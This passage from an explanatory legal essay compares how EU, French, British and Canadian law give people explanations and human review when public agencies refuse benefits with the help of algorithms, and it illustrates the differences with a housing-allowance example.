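All four articles were originally due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three. A public authority whose system is already running when the high-risk rules start has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. The original Act set that deadline, but the postponement lets more systems qualify for it, so an agency that launches a model in November 2027 can now wait almost three years to comply.

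Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* could help people whom the GDPR leaves out. It gives a right to an explanation to anyone who considers that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, points out that this includes decisions with a human in the loop. But the explanation may include less about the model than the GDPR requires. An agency could write to a claimant that software had flagged the claim and that an official had then found two adults registered at the address, without saying why the software had flagged it.

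The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. If a claimant invoked the right today, the agency would probably answer that no system is classified as high-risk yet. If its system is an old one, it might give a similar answer until 2030. Once the right applies, a claimant can complain to a national regulator if the agency ignores it.

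These duties do not apply to all software. The Act does not cover programs that only apply rules written by people, so it would probably have left out Robodebt, although the GDPR covers schemes of that kind. A tool that only prepares material for an official can also fall outside the high-risk class if it does not profile people. The provider is the first to assess whether its tool is high-risk, and has an obvious interest in finding that it is not.

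### France's limit on software that rewrites its own rules

France had already gone further for its own public bodies. The Digital Republic Act of 2016 lets people ask how far an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about them, which data it used and where the data came from, which parameters and weights it applied to their situation, and what operations it performed. This right applies even when the algorithm only helped an official, with exclusions for matters such as national security.

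In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council accepted a law that let public bodies take some individual decisions by algorithm alone, because of the conditions attached to it. The agency must tell the person that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. If secrecy prevents that explanation, the agency cannot let the algorithm decide alone. The person can ask the agency to reconsider, and it must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm. Fully automated decisions cannot use sensitive data.

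The Council added that an agency must control its algorithm, including any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail how the algorithm treated a particular person. The Council therefore held that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for an individual decision if it can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

This still allows learned models. An agency could train a model, test it, freeze the weights and approve each later version, as long as it could still explain the results. It would need records of every version. The Dutch tax authority kept no such records in the early years of its childcare model, so it could not have explained the scores from those years in this way.

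### Britain: safeguards that depend on the absence of a person

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Significant decisions by software alone are now generally lawful, with stricter rules for sensitive data, but Article 22C requires the agency to tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

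A decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not fully define the phrase, but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets ministers specify cases that do or do not qualify. The European guidelines of 2017 are still a sensible starting point, since a reviewer who lacks the power, knowledge or time to reach a different answer contributes very little. A clerk who approves 200 results in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which may be enough to check a date of birth but is hardly enough to read a file and form a view.

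How often reviewers change the software's results is also useful evidence, though it can mislead. If they change one result in 10,000, they may be approving results without checking them, or the software may be very good at simple cases. An agency could find out which by slipping in a few cases with known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch. Without such a test, a claimant will struggle to prove that the review of her case was a formality, because the agency holds all the evidence.

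If a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, none of the Article 22C safeguards applies, even if the model heavily influenced the result. The claimant can still use any ordinary right of appeal, request her personal data, and seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. British courts can take the recent CJEU rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

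### Huq's argument from the Tameside case

Judicial review may offer more protection against a model's bad advice than it first appears to. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that a public authority which relies substantially on a model has a duty to inquire into the model as well as the facts of the case. This is a legal argument from December 2026, not a ruling.

Huq derives the duty from a dispute in the 1970s over grammar schools, which select their pupils. Tameside's council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the original plan. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time for the new school year, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate.

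In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, rather than whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage without them.

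Later courts have given public bodies a lot of freedom over what to investigate. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that a court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, even if further inquiries would have been sensible.

Huq thinks a duty to examine models fits within this standard. The more weight an official gives a system's recommendation, the more a rational decision may depend on knowing whether the system is suitable and reliable. Paul Craig, who writes a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether the existing standard is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the standard already adapts to the circumstances.

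The argument would be easy to apply to the Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews. If a court accepted it, a refused applicant could ask how the department knew the summaries were reliable. The department could point to its pilot, and the applicant could reply that specialists had checked hardly any summaries since.

The 2020 *Bridges* ruling gives some support to Huq's position, although it concerned a different duty. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty because they had never tried to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal how it had trained the software. The court found this understandable but did not accept it as an excuse for the police.

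Even if judges agreed with Huq, the authorities found in breach of the duty would mainly be those that had done little or no testing. An authority that had commissioned a mediocre study might well satisfy a court. A successful claimant would also usually get only a new decision, which might be another refusal, and she would not necessarily receive an explanation of how the model had processed her case.

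### Canada: duties that rise with the impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, applies to federal departments whether their software replaces an official's judgement or only assists it. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The answers place the system at one of four levels, with these duties in the original version:

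| Level | Likely effects | Who may decide | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software alone | General account of common results, for example on a website |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | Software alone | On request, after a refusal |
| III | High, hard to reverse | A person must take the final decision | With every refusal |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | A person must take the final decision | With every refusal |

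A 2023 revision specified what an explanation should cover, including the system's role, the data and criteria, and the main factors behind the decision. The department must also tell people how to challenge a result.

The level therefore determines most of the protection, and the department calculates the level itself. The questionnaire produces an impact score as a percentage, and level III starts just above 50%. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures that reduce risk, such as consultation and data checks, it can deduct 15% from its score. A system that scored 58% would then drop from level III to level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the decision. The measures may well make the system safer, but they do not give the claimant a person to talk to.

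There is little evidence on compliance. By 2024 departments had published fewer than 30 assessments, while researchers at Western University in Ontario had compiled a register of about 300 automated tools in the federal government. Many of those tools made no decisions about individuals or were older than the directive, so the gap is not a count of breaches. But it suggests that the published assessments give a very incomplete picture of what the government uses.

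The directive is an internal government policy, so breaking it mainly has consequences inside the civil service. A person refused a benefit can use the ordinary appeal for that benefit or seek judicial review, where the department's failure to follow its own policy may help her case. She cannot sue simply because the department assigned its system the wrong level.

### One refusal, with and without an official

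Rosa, who lives alone, applies for a housing allowance. A machine-learning model estimates the chance that an applicant has an undeclared partner, and the agency's policy is to refuse anyone who scores above 0.8. Rosa scores 0.83, mainly because her brother is registered at her flat so that he can receive post. In one version, the software refuses her overnight. In the other, an official with the power to disagree looks at the score and the file, then signs the refusal.

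| | Software refuses her alone | An official reviews and signs |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the GDPR | Unlawful unless legislation authorises it; if it does, she can get an explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest | No Article 22 rights; she can see her data and correct mistakes |
| EU, under Article 86 once it takes effect | An explanation, if the GDPR does not already give her one | An explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision |
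| France | Notice that an algorithm decided, an explanation on request, and reconsideration by a person | An explanation on request of how the algorithm contributed |
| Britain | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest | None of these under Article 22C; ordinary appeal and judicial review |
| Canada, at level II | Lawful, with an explanation on request | The same explanation |
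| Canada, at level III | Not allowed | An explanation with the refusal |

In the automated version, a good explanation would tell Rosa that she would have scored 0.4 and received the allowance if nobody else had been registered at her address. She could then send proof of where her brother lives. If the software had refused her in Britain, she could also insist that a person look at the proof.

When an official signs a refusal, the applicant may not need a special right to an explanation, because an ordinary refusal letter might say that she lives with another adult. But if the letter says only that her circumstances do not meet the conditions, she has nothing to correct. In Britain she could request her personal data and might find her brother's name in the file. In France she could ask for the parameters and weights the model applied to her.

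A careful official would have phoned Rosa and cleared up the mistake in five minutes, which would have helped her more than any explanation. It makes sense for the law to treat a refusal signed by an official differently from one made by software alone if the official checks the case like this. If the official signs because the score is above 0.8, Rosa should have the same rights as if the software had refused her alone, but to use them she first has to find out why the official signed.

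### Trade secrets

Companies that sell models to governments often object that explaining the models would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal such a secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU held that such a blanket rule conflicts with the GDPR. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

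This protects a defendant or claimant better than the approach in *State v. Loomis*, where the judge did not see the vendor's formula either. But it depends on the regulator or judge having enough time and expertise. Dun & Bradstreet's customer won a final decision in October 2019, but the CJEU did not rule on what the company had to tell her until more than five years later. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

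Governments can avoid much of this by settling access to the software before they buy it. Canada's directive requires departments to keep the right to inspect and test proprietary systems. The French rule also gives agencies an incentive to do this, because it bars them from fully automating decisions with software they cannot explain.

### Gaming the system

The Dutch government kept SyRI's indicators secret, and Allegheny County told its staff little about its model, because both feared manipulation. The fear is reasonable where a claimant can easily change or invent a fact. If people knew that an agency never checked claims below €500, fraudsters would claim €499.

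An explanation to one person reveals much less than a published list of thresholds. Many facts are hard to fake, such as age, or easy for an agency to verify, such as the number of adults registered at an address. Some changes in behaviour are welcome, such as starting to report income on time. An agency can also check some claims at random, so that a low score does not guarantee avoiding a check. The GDPR lets legislatures restrict the right to an explanation, but only by a law that is necessary and proportionate and sets out the limits and safeguards.

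Another option is for outside auditors to test a system's inputs and outputs without publishing its code. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm usually want somebody to act, and that an explanation may not bring that about. An audit could show whether a model like Rosa's was unfair to people who receive post for relatives, but Rosa would still need to know why she was refused.

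### Cost

The European Parliament and Council gave the cost of complying before technical standards were ready as their main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the delay does not go far enough because the demands on high-risk systems are themselves excessive, and describes the changes as more cosmetic than real.

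A company that builds medical devices or hiring software has good reason to wait for standards. An agency has less reason to wait if it only has to tell a claimant what role a model played in her refusal, because it can do that in a letter. Delay also shifts work to other people. If the agency saves an hour by not explaining a refusal, the claimant may spend several days trying to work out what went wrong, and an appeal body may spend longer still.

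### Reviews in name only

Distinguishing between automated and assisted decisions gives agencies an incentive to have a person sign off on them. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that many risks of discrimination are similar in both, partly because of automation bias, and quotes researchers who found that reviewers often lack the time, context or skills to decide a case properly. Green doubts that even well-designed oversight works in general.

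The British test and the European guidelines do not count token reviews as human involvement, and the SCHUFA ruling can apply to a score that effectively settles the matter before an official sees it. Article 86 and the French rules give people a right to an explanation even when the review was genuine, which reduces the incentive to add a token signature. The AI Act will require overseers to have training and authority, but cannot guarantee that they will use either.

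Better records would help more claimants than a better definition of "meaningful" human involvement. If agencies had to record how long each reviewer spent, the result the model proposed and the reasons for any change, a court could see whether officials were really deciding. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires agencies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, and those logs might contain some of this information. But a claimant who learns a year later that a model was involved may find that the agency has already deleted them.
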